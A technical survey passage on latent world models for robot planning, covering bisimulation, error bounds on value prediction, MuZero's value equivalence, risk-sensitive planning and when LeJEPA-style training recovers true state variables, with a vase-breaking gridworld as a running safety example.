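In *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction*, Havens, Ouyang and colleagues (2019) trained a latent only to predict rewards several steps ahead. Their agent saw up to 15 pendulums and earned reward for swinging up one of them, while random actions drove the rest. The latent kept three dimensions as pendulums were added, and its reward predictions stayed fairly accurate, whereas a model that predicted the full state got worse almost immediately. The latent did better because it left out up to 14 moving pendulums, which would be unsafe if any of them could hit someone.

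### Adding a cost for the vase

Now suppose the model also predicts a cost $c$, which is 1 on the move that breaks the vase and 0 on every other move. The move from S to V has a cost of 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is already broken. The position-only latent allows only one prediction for both cases. If half of the recorded moves from S to V begin with an intact vase, the best prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 on each of those moves. The model can predict the cost correctly only if the encoder gives (S, intact) and (S, broken) different latents.

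Cost prediction alone requires the latent to distinguish an intact vase from a broken one only at S, the one square from which the robot can break it. Next-latent prediction extends this requirement to the detour. The robot can step from D1 back to S, where the latent depends on the state of the vase, so the latent at D1 must also record whether the vase is intact. The same reasoning then applies to D2 and D3. At G the task is over, so the encoder may merge the intact and broken states again.

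Even if the latent includes the vase, the robot may still break it. Suppose the planner maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. With the vase intact, the short route is worth $0.9-\lambda$ and the detour 0.729, so the robot takes the detour only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.171. With $\lambda=0.1$, the planner chooses the short route even though the model correctly predicts the breakage. A hard constraint of zero predicted cost would rule out the short route while the vase is intact.

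Self-prediction, then, is sufficient relative to the signals that the model predicts. Training a latent to predict a cost for breaking a vase does not ensure that it keeps information about the lamp next to it. The designer can either predict a cost for every hazard they can think of or keep enough information to name the hazards later. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) supports the second option by restating a standard result that an exact belief about the hidden state, combined with known models of the environment, is enough to compute optimal values for any reward defined on that state. A cost is a negative reward, so this covers costs that nobody had thought of when the encoder was trained.

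But exact beliefs are infeasible to compute from camera images, and approximate ones take up capacity. When Gelada and colleagues added various prediction tasks to an Atari-playing agent, predicting the next latent helped more than reconstructing the current image or predicting the next one. They attribute this to the irrelevant detail that image prediction forces into the latent. Designers therefore have a good reason to prefer latents that leave out detail, but the benchmark scores that favor this choice don't measure side effects such as broken vases.

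### Bisimulation, exact and graded

Zhu places today's latent world models in a line of research that includes bisimulation, an older definition of when two states behave alike. A bisimulation sorts states into groups so that, for every action, any two states in the same group have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group. Giving every state its own group satisfies this trivially, so two states are called bisimilar only if they share a group in the coarsest sorting that works. In the game Asteroids, for example, two scenes that differ only in the colors of the asteroids are bisimilar.

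Ni and colleagues show that an encoder is self-predictive exactly when the states it merges form the groups of a bisimulation, provided that "same reward" means the same expected reward. In the vase room, (S, intact) and (S, broken) are bisimilar if only position affects the reward, but not if the cost counts too.

Exact bisimulation is all or nothing: a difference of one millionth in the reward separates two states as completely as a difference of a million. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance $d$, which solves

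$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\big|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)\big|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s_1,a),P(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\big)\Big].$$

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into the other, where moving probability from one state to another costs its amount times the distance $d$ between them. The definition is circular, but the equation has exactly one solution, and that distance is zero precisely for bisimilar states. It also limits how far optimal values can differ:

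$$|V^*(s_1)-V^*(s_2)|\le \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{1-\gamma}.$$

If we subtract the cost from the reward in the vase room with $\lambda=1$, the intact and broken versions of the state at S are $0.1\times1=0.1$ apart. At D1, where the breakage is one step further away, the distance is 0.09. It is 0.081 at D2 and about 0.073 at D3. For a vase 50 steps away, it would be about 0.0005. A latent space that copies these distances places a safe state very close to a doomed one when the accident is far enough in the future, so a small encoding error can confuse the two.

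Gelada and colleagues prove that if training brings the reward and next-latent errors to zero for every state and action, and the model's rewards and transitions vary smoothly enough, then two states with the same latent have bisimulation distance zero. This guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) later brought bisimulation to the family of models that includes LeWorldModel.

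### How much error the guarantees allow

Trained models meet none of these conditions exactly, so the useful theorems are about approximate self-prediction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the predicted reward over all states and actions, and $\delta$ the largest Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next latent. Suppose also that the model's value function for a policy changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the latent space. $K$ is called its Lipschitz constant. Gelada and colleagues prove that, for a policy $\pi$ that acts on latents, the model's value $\bar Q^\pi$ satisfies

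$$\big|Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\bar Q^{\pi}(e(s),a)\big|\le\frac{\varepsilon+\gamma K\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Each step adds a reward error of at most $\varepsilon$. An error of $\delta$ in the next latent changes the value that follows by at most $K\delta$, discounted by $\gamma$. Summing the discounted errors over all steps gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

What matters for planning is how much worse the model's best policy $\bar\pi^*$ is than the truly best one. For this they prove

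$$V^*(s)-V^{\bar\pi^*}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma K_R\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K_P)},$$

where $K_R$ and $K_P$ are the Lipschitz constants of the model's rewards and transitions. This is twice the previous bound with $K=K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$. The factor of two arises because the model may overrate the policy it selects and underrate the best one.

The theorem requires $K_P<1/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the model may not increase the distance between two nearby latents by more than about 1 percent per step, which excludes many unstable systems. Gelada and colleagues call the assumption relatively strong and point out that it is unnecessary if every episode ends after a finite time.

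Subramanian and colleagues prove a counterpart for partially observable problems, in which $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ bound the errors for every possible history and action. The value error is at most

$$\alpha=\frac{\varepsilon+\gamma\rho\,\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

and the loss from following the model's best policy is at most $2\alpha$. The factor $\rho$ depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. For the Wasserstein distance it is the Lipschitz constant of the model's optimal value function.

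Now put in numbers that would count as an accurate model: $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.01$, $K=\rho=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$. The value error can be as large as

$$\frac{0.01+0.99\times10\times0.01}{0.01}=10.9,$$

and the loss as large as 21.8. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100, so the guarantee allows the planner to lose more than a fifth of everything there is to gain. A policy that collects the full reward for 152 steps and then wrecks the robot, earning nothing from then on, loses only 21.7. To bring the guaranteed loss below 1, both errors would have to be under 0.0005.

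The bound on the value error applies to costs as well as rewards. The robot can break the vase only once, so the true discounted cost lies between 0 and 1, and an error bound of 10.9 is useless. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 with the same $K$ and $\gamma$, the model's cost and transition errors would have to be about 0.00005.

Other ways of measuring distance don't necessarily give a useful bound. Subramanian and colleagues also give a version of the bound for total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the probabilities in two distributions. With the same $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $\gamma$, the bound on the loss is 101, which is more than any policy can lose.

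Small model errors can cause large real losses, so loose mathematics does not explain all of this. In their convention, a total variation distance of 0.01 means that the model misplaces half a percent of the probability. For example, a robot might earn a reward of 1 per step but have a half-percent chance at each step of breaking down permanently. Under a model that omits the breakdowns, this routine is worth 100, but its true value is about 67. The planner would choose it over a perfectly safe routine that earns 0.99 per step and is worth 99, losing about a third of the achievable reward.

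Prediction errors add up less over short horizons. The planner of Havens and colleagues looks 12 steps ahead. If each of the 12 predicted rewards is within 0.01 of the truth for every sequence of actions, the predicted total is within 0.12, and the chosen plan is at most 0.24 worse than the best 12-step plan. But this bound assumes accurate predictions up to 12 steps ahead, which are harder to achieve than accurate one-step predictions, and it doesn't cover anything after the twelfth step.

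### Worst-case errors and average errors

All of these bounds depend on the largest error anywhere. Training minimizes the average error over the recorded data, which can be small even when the largest error is large. A mean error of 0.01 could come from an error of 0.01 on every step, or from perfect predictions on 9,999 steps and an error of 100 on one.

The gap can be wide, as in the vase example. Suppose the recordings come from a careful operator who always takes the detour. No recorded move breaks the vase, so the cost is always zero and the position-only encoder predicts it with an average error of 0. But the encoder's error is 1 for the unrecorded move from S to V with the vase intact.

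Gelada and colleagues do have a version for average errors. If $\varepsilon_\pi$ and $\delta_\pi$ are the mean errors over the states and actions that policy $\pi$ itself encounters in the long run, then the mean value error over those same states and actions is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_\pi+\gamma K\delta_\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

Neural networks can at least minimize averages of this kind, but the average has to be over the planner's own behavior. The recordings usually come from a different policy, and a planner that searches for high predicted scores tends to find plans whose scores the model overestimates.

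Even with the right average, the guarantee is weak for rare states. When Gelada and colleagues bound how different the true values of two states with the same latent can be, the error term includes the factor

$$\frac{1}{d_\pi(s_1)}+\frac{1}{d_\pi(s_2)},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the fraction of time that the policy spends in state $s$. For two states that each come up once in 10,000 steps, this factor is 20,000. With mean errors of 0.01 and the other numbers as before, the bound is 218,000, on a scale where no value exceeds 100. Near-accidents are rare under any reasonably careful policy, so these are the states for which the theorem guarantees least.

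Measuring the planner's own errors also requires running the planner. In the vase room, the robot would have to break some vases to supply the missing data, unless the designer has a simulator that already includes the vases.

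## Models that only need to predict value

A self-predictive latent has to forecast its own future, including parts that make no difference to any decision. MuZero's training drops that demand, because its model only has to predict rewards, values and recommended moves. The theory behind this choice starts from what a planner does with a model. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, a planner can take any guess $v$ at how good each state is and improve it by looking one step ahead:

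$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')\;\big|\;s\big].$$

This step is the Bellman operator, and repeating it turns any initial guess into the true value function $V^\pi$.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines value equivalence relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$. A model is value-equivalent to the environment if both give the same Bellman update $\mathcal T_\pi v$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal V$. The model may include state transitions that never occur in the environment, as long as these updates match.

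### How the choice of policies narrows the models

Each policy or function we add to the sets adds a condition, so the class of admissible models can shrink but never grow. Take a world with 20 states and 5 actions whose rewards we already know. The model has to supply 20 next-state probabilities for each of the 100 state-action pairs. Five policies cover all the pairs if each always takes a different action. Every function $v$ then adds one linear equation per pair, because the model's average of $v$ over the next states has to equal the true average. With 20 linearly independent functions, each pair has 20 equations for its 20 unknowns, so only the true model is left.

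The principle is useful when the sets are smaller than this, because smaller sets allow models that are easier to learn or store. Grimm and colleagues prove that the usual method, which fits the most likely transition probabilities, can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one.

The follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), removes the need to choose functions. A model is properly value-equivalent for $\Pi$ if every policy in $\Pi$ has the same value function in the model, $\hat V^\pi$, as in the environment, $V^\pi$. Many models can meet this condition even if $\Pi$ contains every policy. If some part of the state affects no policy's value, the model can give that part any dynamics. For example, if a robot's reward ignores a vase, the model could predict that the vase survives every collision.

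For maximizing expected reward, it is enough that the model and the environment agree on all deterministic policies, meaning those that always take the same action in the same state. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal deterministic policy in the environment and $\hat\pi$ an optimal one in the model. Then

$$V^{\hat\pi}=\hat V^{\hat\pi}\;\ge\;\hat V^{\pi^*}=V^{\pi^*}.$$

The two equalities hold because each policy has the same value in the model as in the environment. The inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model. Therefore $\hat\pi$ is also optimal in the environment.

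The set has to be so large because the proof requires agreement on $\hat\pi$, and nobody knows in advance which policy that will be. Grimm and colleagues point out that leaving out a single deterministic policy removes the guarantee, since that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it. For safety, it is worse if the model overvalues an omitted policy that ends in an accident, because the planner will then choose it. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has $5^{20}$ deterministic policies, or about 95 trillion, so training can't cover them one by one.

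Even a model that satisfies the condition perfectly can be useless for checking a route. Grimm and colleagues trained models of Four Rooms, a small grid world. One model assigned every policy the same values as the environment, but it often predicted diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow. The errors in its transitions cancelled out in the values. A safety check that searched this model's predicted route for forbidden squares would be checking a route that the agent can't take.

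### What MuZero's loss enforces

MuZero encodes a recorded state and then runs its forward model for $K$ steps with the recorded actions. In a simplified form, its loss at time $t$ is

$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\big(V_{t+k}-\hat v(\hat z_{t+k})\big)^2+\big(r_{t+k}-\hat r(\hat z_{t+k})\big)^2\Big],$$

where the target $V_{t+k}$ adds up the next few recorded rewards and a discounted estimate of the value after them. Grimm and colleagues show that, if the errors in the value estimate are smooth enough, the average of this loss times a constant is an upper limit on the squared error in proper value equivalence. But this holds for one policy only, the behavior policy. Lowering the loss therefore brings the model into agreement with the environment about the policy that collected the data, whereas the theorem on optimal planning requires agreement about all the deterministic ones.

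To narrow this gap, researchers stored earlier versions of MuZero's policy and trained the model to predict the values of those as well. The median score across 57 Atari games rose slightly.

### Competence at many goals requires a model

Value equivalence describes how little a model needs if there is one reward function. An agent that has to achieve many different goals needs a fuller model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent must have learned how its environment works, even if nobody trained it to predict anything.

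Their goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as "reach this state eventually" or "be in that state at the next step", and choices between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The theorem assumes that for every goal of this kind the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

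$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof recovers each probability from the agent's choices in a series of bets. Say we want to know how often a push moves a cart from one square to the next. We give the agent a goal with two options: either at most $k$ of the next $n$ pushes from that square succeed, or more than $k$ do. The agent's first action commits it to one option, and a competent agent picks the more likely one unless the two are almost equally likely. We raise $k$ until the agent switches options. This $k$ is close to the typical number of successes, so $k/n$ estimates the probability.

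Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only the immediate outcome of an action, because such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

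Richens and colleagues think this could be useful for safety, because it suggests that engineers could extract a world model from a capable agent built without one and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable.

However, the guarantee is weakest for rare events, relative to their probability. With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error for a transition that happens half the time is at most 0.075. For a breakdown with a probability of 0.005, the bound is 0.0105, more than twice that probability, so the agent may behave as if breakdowns never happen. To guarantee an error of at most half the true probability, the agent would need to be competent at goals with about 1,770 sub-goals.

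The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state. This excludes anything irreversible, such as breaking a vase, and therefore many of the accidents that safe planning is meant to prevent.

The result also assumes that the agent sees the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption and also allows agents that randomize their choices, provided $\delta$ is below one half. But the goals must still refer to the true states. If they refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without modeling the underlying world. V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel receive their goals as images, so success at many goals would not guarantee that systems like these model a hazard the camera can't show.

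### Equal averages, different worst cases

Planning for the highest expected reward ignores how the outcomes are spread around the average. Suppose a robot can deliver a load by a fast route or a slow one. On the fast route, the reward is 10 in 98 percent of trips, but in the other 2 percent the load tips over and the reward is −90. The average is $0.98\times10-0.02\times90=8$. The slow route always earns 7, so the planner picks the fast route.

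Suppose one model reproduces these outcomes exactly and another predicts that the fast route always earns 8. Both assign the correct value to every policy, including one that picks a route at random, so the second model is properly value-equivalent. A planner that maximizes expected reward takes the fast route with either model, which is the correct choice by that criterion.

A more cautious planner could maximize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes up to some fraction. For the worst 5 percent of trips on the fast route, the first model gives

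$$\frac{0.02\times(-90)+0.03\times10}{0.05}=-30,$$

so the planner takes the slow route, which scores 7. With the second model the fast route scores 8, and the same cautious planner takes it.

In *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) prove that a planner's criterion is safe to use with every properly value-equivalent model only if it depends on nothing but the expected return (the return is the total discounted reward). They also show that, for criteria that give little weight to good outcomes, in some environments the planner does much worse than it could, whatever state it starts from.

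Kastner and colleagues' remedy is to require the model and the environment to agree on the whole probability distribution of the return under every policy. A plan that is optimal in such a model is optimal in the environment for any risk measure. Full distributions are infinite-dimensional, though, so a program can only approximate them. They therefore propose matching a chosen list of statistics, which limits the risk measures a planner can use. If the model matches the mean and variance, for instance, a planner can subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, but it can't calculate the average of the worst 5 percent of returns.

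Changing the planner alone doesn't help. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) describes a tree search that keeps the sampled outcomes of each action and ranks actions by CVaR. With the second delivery model, this search would never sample a tipped load.

Standard training can even favor the second model. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) studies MuZero-type losses for models that produce random samples. Such a loss compares the value of one sampled prediction with the value of one real outcome. Because the two samples are independent, the expected loss is the squared difference between their means plus the variances of the real outcome and the model's prediction. A model can therefore lower its loss by predicting less variation than there is. On the fast route, the outcomes have a variance of 196, so the accurate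 model has an expected loss of 392, while the model that always predicts 8 has an expected loss of 196.

Voelcker and colleagues correct this by using at least two samples from the model to estimate the variance of its predictions, then subtracting that variance from the loss. The corrected loss still compares only averages, so the two delivery models score the same. MuZero's model is deterministic, so it doesn't have this bias, but it can't represent a spread of outcomes. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can predict one-step values correctly in a random environment. This result justifies using a deterministic model to maximize expected reward, but not to avoid rare accidents.

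A designer who can name the failure in advance can more simply have the model predict a cost for it, as with the vase. If a tipped load has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, the expected undiscounted total cost is the probability of failure. A model that is value-equivalent for this cost too has to predict 0.02 for the fast route, and the planner can reject any plan whose predicted cost is above a chosen limit. Such limits sometimes make it optimal to choose between actions at random, so agreement on deterministic policies may no longer be enough. Grimm and colleagues give a three-state example in which a model agrees with the environment on every deterministic policy but not on every random one.

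### How far a trained MuZero model can be trusted

All of this assumes that training achieves value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in three deterministic environments: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), a version of Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents for each of the first two and 20 for Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the discounted reward the model predicted with the reward the real environment gave.

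MuZero's predictions were nearly perfect over short horizons when the actions came from its behavior policy. The errors grew steadily as the horizon approached the number of steps used in training, which was 10 for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 for Breakout. So the models weren't fully value-equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

The models were less accurate for other behavior. He and colleagues tested every action sequence of length 8 in Cart Pole and length 4 in the other two environments, and found larger errors for sequences the behavior policy was less likely to choose. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander early models made large errors in evaluating the better policies that came later. A planner can't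 reliably find a better policy if its model evaluates that policy inaccurately.

MuZero still plans well, and part of the reason lies in its search. At each branch of the tree, the search picks the action with the highest

$$Q(z,a)+c\,\pi_\theta(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)},$$

where $N$ counts earlier visits, $c$ sets the strength of the second term, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy prior, a network that learns to imitate the moves the search has chosen before. The second term steers the search toward familiar actions.

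He and colleagues replaced this prior with one that treats all actions equally, and estimated the values at the ends of branches by random play inside the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and did poorly in Cart Pole, although the same search did much better in Cart Pole when it used the true rules instead of the learned model. With the prior restored, searching in the learned model gave limited improvements over the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and none in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the errors along the simulated paths were smaller when the prior guided the search. The prior speeds up the search, as it did in AlphaZero, but it also keeps the search where the model is accurate.

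This protection depends on how the system behaved when it collected the data. If it behaved carefully, staying close to that behavior is a sensible precaution. But an emergency may call for an action that the behavior policy rarely took, and the model's value estimates are least reliable for such actions. The study covers the original MuZero, without the latent-prediction losses that some later agents add, and He and colleagues caution against extending its conclusions to those agents.

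### Better planning with worse latent predictions

In October 2026, Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, applied value equivalence to robots and simulated walkers that learn to reach goals from recordings alone. Any later moment in a recording can serve as a goal. If it lies $d$ steps ahead and each step before it costs 1, the return is

$$-\big(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{d-1}\big)=-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

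VPFlow trains its encoder, forward model and value function together to predict a fixed value target at each imagined step. Computing this target does not require later value estimates. The training never compares a predicted latent with the latent of the real next observation.

VPFlow reached the goal in an average of 63.2 percent of trials over 17 datasets in which the agent receives the simulator's state, and 37.6 percent over 13 image datasets. The best method without a world model in Hu and Xu's comparison reached 32.9 and 27.5 percent, but the comparison left out hierarchical methods, which generate their own intermediate goals. Hu and Xu then trained a second version of their system to predict the next latent instead. On four datasets, this cut the error in the predicted latents by one to eight orders of magnitude, but the success rate didn't improve on any of them. It fell from 78.4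 to 28.0 percent on the scene-play dataset, and from 79.2 percent to zero on the image dataset visual-cube-single.

Hu and Xu blame collapse for the drop to zero, saying the encoder learned a latent that was trivial to predict. That version had no anti-collapse term and no stop-gradient on its targets, so its failure is not evidence that predicting latents hurts planning in systems such as LeWorldModel, which guard against collapse.

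Encoder collapse can't explain the drop on scene-play, because there the system uses the simulator's state directly as the latent and has no learned encoder. One possible cause is that the second version trained its value function only on real states, while the planner applies that function to predicted states. VPFlow trains the function on predicted states. The scene-play result is therefore better evidence than the cube result that value training helps planning, but it comes from one dataset and doesn't isolate the cause.

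Hu and Xu also ran LeWorldModel, PLDM and TD-MPC2 on the 13 image datasets, and all three scored zero on 12 of them. These systems have safeguards against collapse, but they search directly over actions, which may explain much of their failure. VPFlow's own model averaged 10.0 percent success over all 30 datasets when paired with a search over actions, compared with 28.0 percent with no search. VPFlow's standard search reached 52.1 percent. It varies the random input of a policy trained to imitate the recordings, so its plans stay close to recorded behavior. These results fit what He and colleagues found in MuZero.

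VPFlow's value counts only the steps to the goal, so it doesn't penalize a route that runs into a bystander. Neither does LeWorldModel's planning cost. Adding a hazard detector afterwards would be difficult because the imagined latents drift away from the latents of real observations. A detector trained on real observations would have to classify latents unlike any in its training data.

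## When prediction recovers the world's true variables

A hazard detector needs latents with a fixed relation to the true state, and training on values alone doesn't guarantee one. An identifiability theorem provides that guarantee by showing that every optimal encoder recovers the true variables up to a stated ambiguity. A designer with such a guarantee could train the latent first and specify the hazards later, because every limit on a true variable would correspond to some limit on the latent.

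### Why separate images are not enough

Suppose the state consists of $N$ variables $s=(s_1,\dots,s_N)$, such as positions, angles and brightness, and a camera turns them into an image $o=g(s)$, which is the encoder's only input. The function $g$ is unknown and strongly nonlinear, since moving a cup by a centimeter changes many pixels at once.

If a world has two true variables, each an independent standard Gaussian, its states form a round cloud when plotted as points. Turning each point around the origin by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin swirls the cloud. Individual points move, but the cloud looks the same because it is round. A second world could have the swirled variables as its true variables, and a camera that undoes the swirl before taking the picture. Both worlds would produce the same images equally often, so no method that looks only at separate images can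 tell them apart. SIGReg can't help, because the swirled latents are exactly Gaussian too. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) trace the general result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen, who showed in 1999 that observations alone don't identify the variables behind a nonlinear mixture.

The order of the images in time can help identify the original variables. Two successive states usually lie at slightly different distances from the origin, so the swirl turns them by different angles and tends to move them apart. A loss that pulls successive latents together therefore favors the original variables over the swirled ones.

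### The LeJEPA theorem

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, turned this idea into a theorem about LeJEPA, the training method that introduced SIGReg. Their world meets three conditions:

- Independence: the variables are independent of one another, and the way each one changes doesn't depend on the others.
- Stationarity: the state has the same probability distribution at both moments.
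- Additive noise: the next value of each variable is a function of its present value plus noise that is independent of that value.

For the main theorem they also assume that the variables are standard Gaussians and that the function in the last condition is linear. This gives

$$s'=\rho\,s+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. The first cart with a tilting load is such a world, with $\rho=0.8$ and the random actions as its noise.

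LeJEPA has no forward model. It minimizes the alignment loss, which is the squared distance between successive latents, while SIGReg keeps the latents Gaussian:

$$\min\;\mathbb E\,\lVert z'-z\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I_N).$$

The theorem assumes that SIGReg has fully succeeded and that the latent has exactly as many dimensions as the world has variables. Each latent coordinate then has variance 1, so the loss equals $2N-2\sum_i\mathbb E[z_i'z_i]$. Minimizing the loss therefore maximizes the correlation between successive values of each coordinate.

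The proof uses the Hermite polynomials, which begin with $s$, $s^2-1$ and $s^3-3s$. They are uncorrelated with one another when $s$ is a standard Gaussian. If we average the quadratic one over the noise, we get

$$\mathbb E[s'^2-1\mid s]=\rho^2s^2+(1-\rho^2)-1=\rho^2(s^2-1).$$

On average, one time step thus multiplies the linear polynomial by $\rho$, the quadratic one by $\rho^2$, and the degree-$k$ one by $\rho^k$. With $\rho=0.9$, these factors are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on.

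Any latent coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 splits into parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and higher, where a product such as $s_1s_2$ counts as degree 2. Let $w_k$ be the share of the variance at degree $k$. Parts of different degrees don't correlate across the time step, so

$$\mathbb E[z_i'z_i]=w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\dots\le\rho .$$

The two sides are equal only if $w_1=1$, which means the coordinate is linear in the true variables. Any nonlinearity moves variance to higher-degree terms and lowers the correlation.

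The loss is therefore at least $2(1-\rho)N$, and an encoder reaches this minimum only if $z=Qs$ for an orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). The latents then change over time by the same rule as the true variables. Klindt and colleagues checked this proof and their others in the proof assistant Lean, with standard background results entered as axioms.

This argument depends only on the covariance of the latents, so in a Gaussian world the penalties of VICReg would work as well as SIGReg. The redundant coordinate that can satisfy those penalties, $\big((z^1)^2-1\big)/\sqrt2$, is a Hermite polynomial of degree 2 when $z^1$ is a true variable. The alignment loss is therefore lower for an unused true variable than for this redundant coordinate.

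In simulations with artificial nonlinear mixing, Klindt and colleagues measured recovery by $R^2$, the share of variation in the true variables that a linear readout of the latent explains. It stayed above 0.999 with up to 2,048 variables. At 4,096 it dropped to 0.66, and a larger batch restored it. The encoder's architecture mirrored the mixing function, so this experiment tests the training objective under favorable conditions, and an ordinary image encoder might not do as well.

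### Why the variables have to be Gaussian

Their next theorem is a converse. If every optimal encoder with uncorrelated, unit-variance latents is linear, then the true variables must be Gaussian.

The reason is that alignment selects the functions of the state that change most slowly. For a single variable with density $p$ and constant noise strength $K$, these functions solve

$$K\big[\varphi''+(\log p)'\varphi'\big]=-\lambda\varphi .$$

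Linear recovery requires $\varphi(s)=s$ to be a solution. Substituting it gives $K(\log p)'=-\lambda s$, and integrating gives $\log p=-\lambda s^2/2K$ plus a constant, so $p$ is Gaussian. For other distributions that the theory covers, the slowest function is still monotonic, so it preserves the order of the values but stretches the spacing between them unevenly.

Gaussian variables alone aren't enough, however. A world could flip the sign of every value between −1 and 1, then shrink the result and add noise. The distribution would stay Gaussian and all three conditions would hold, but the linear functions would no longer have to be the slowest. Klindt and colleagues therefore call the linear transition rule a modeling choice, though they point out that it follows if the variables change continuously in time with noise of constant strength.

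Nicollier and colleagues show that the Gaussian is also no longer special outside flat space. For example, a viewing direction is a point on a sphere. If true directions are uniform on the sphere, and training pushes the latents toward that distribution, every optimal encoder again recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection. A Gaussian target would distort the state. To use this result, a designer has to know the geometry of the hidden variables before training.

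### What a small training error can hide

No trained encoder reaches the exact optimum. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the lowest value possible for latents of the same total variance, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how far their covariance is from the identity matrix. Klindt and colleagues prove that some orthogonal $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert z-Qs\rVert^2\le D+(\varepsilon+D)^2,\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)} .$$

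$D$ limits how much variance can be nonlinear. Moving one unit of variance from degree 1 to degree 2 raises the loss by $2(\rho-\rho^2)=2\rho(1-\rho)$, and moving it to a higher degree raises the loss by more.

With an alignment gap of $\delta=0.018$, a perfect covariance ($\varepsilon=0$) and $\rho=0.9$, we get $D=0.018/0.18=0.1$, so the total error over all the variables is at most 0.11. With $\rho=0.99$, we get $D=0.018/0.0198\approx0.91$, and the limit rises to about 1.7. A latent coordinate unrelated to its variable adds 2 to the total, so a limit of 1.7 nearly allows one variable to be missing.

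An encoder can lose a true variable entirely and still satisfy the bound. Suppose the true variables are the cart's position $w$ and the load's tilt $u$, and the encoder outputs $w$ and $(w^2-1)/\sqrt2$. These outputs have exactly the required covariance but contain no information about the tilt. The training loss exceeds its minimum by $2\rho(1-\rho)$, which is 0.18 at $\rho=0.9$ but only 0.0198 at $\rho=0.99$, and the resulting error of 2 equals the bound. SIGReg would penalize this latent, but the bound takes only the covariance into account.

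Slowly changing video is therefore a difficult case. At 30 frames per second, a variable with a correlation of 0.99 between frames takes about three seconds to lose most of its correlation with its earlier value. Successive frames are almost identical, so a poor encoder has nearly the same loss as a good one. Training on frames further apart helps. At ten frames apart, the correlation is $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$, and the same $\delta$ again gives a limit of about 0.11.

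The comparison holds $\delta$ fixed, but in practice $\delta$ may shrink along with the loss. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the theorem's Gaussian world, $R^2$ rose from 0.67 at a correlation of 0.3 to 0.95 at 0.9 and remained 0.95 at 0.99, so slow change did not hurt recovery when the other premises held.

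When the training data were recordings of a trained policy moving the arm, the spacing between frames affected how well a linear readout could recover the joint angles. Training on consecutive frames gave an $R^2$ of 0.71 for the shoulder angle and −0.03 for the wrist, so the readout could not recover the wrist angle. A spacing of eight frames worked best overall, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist.

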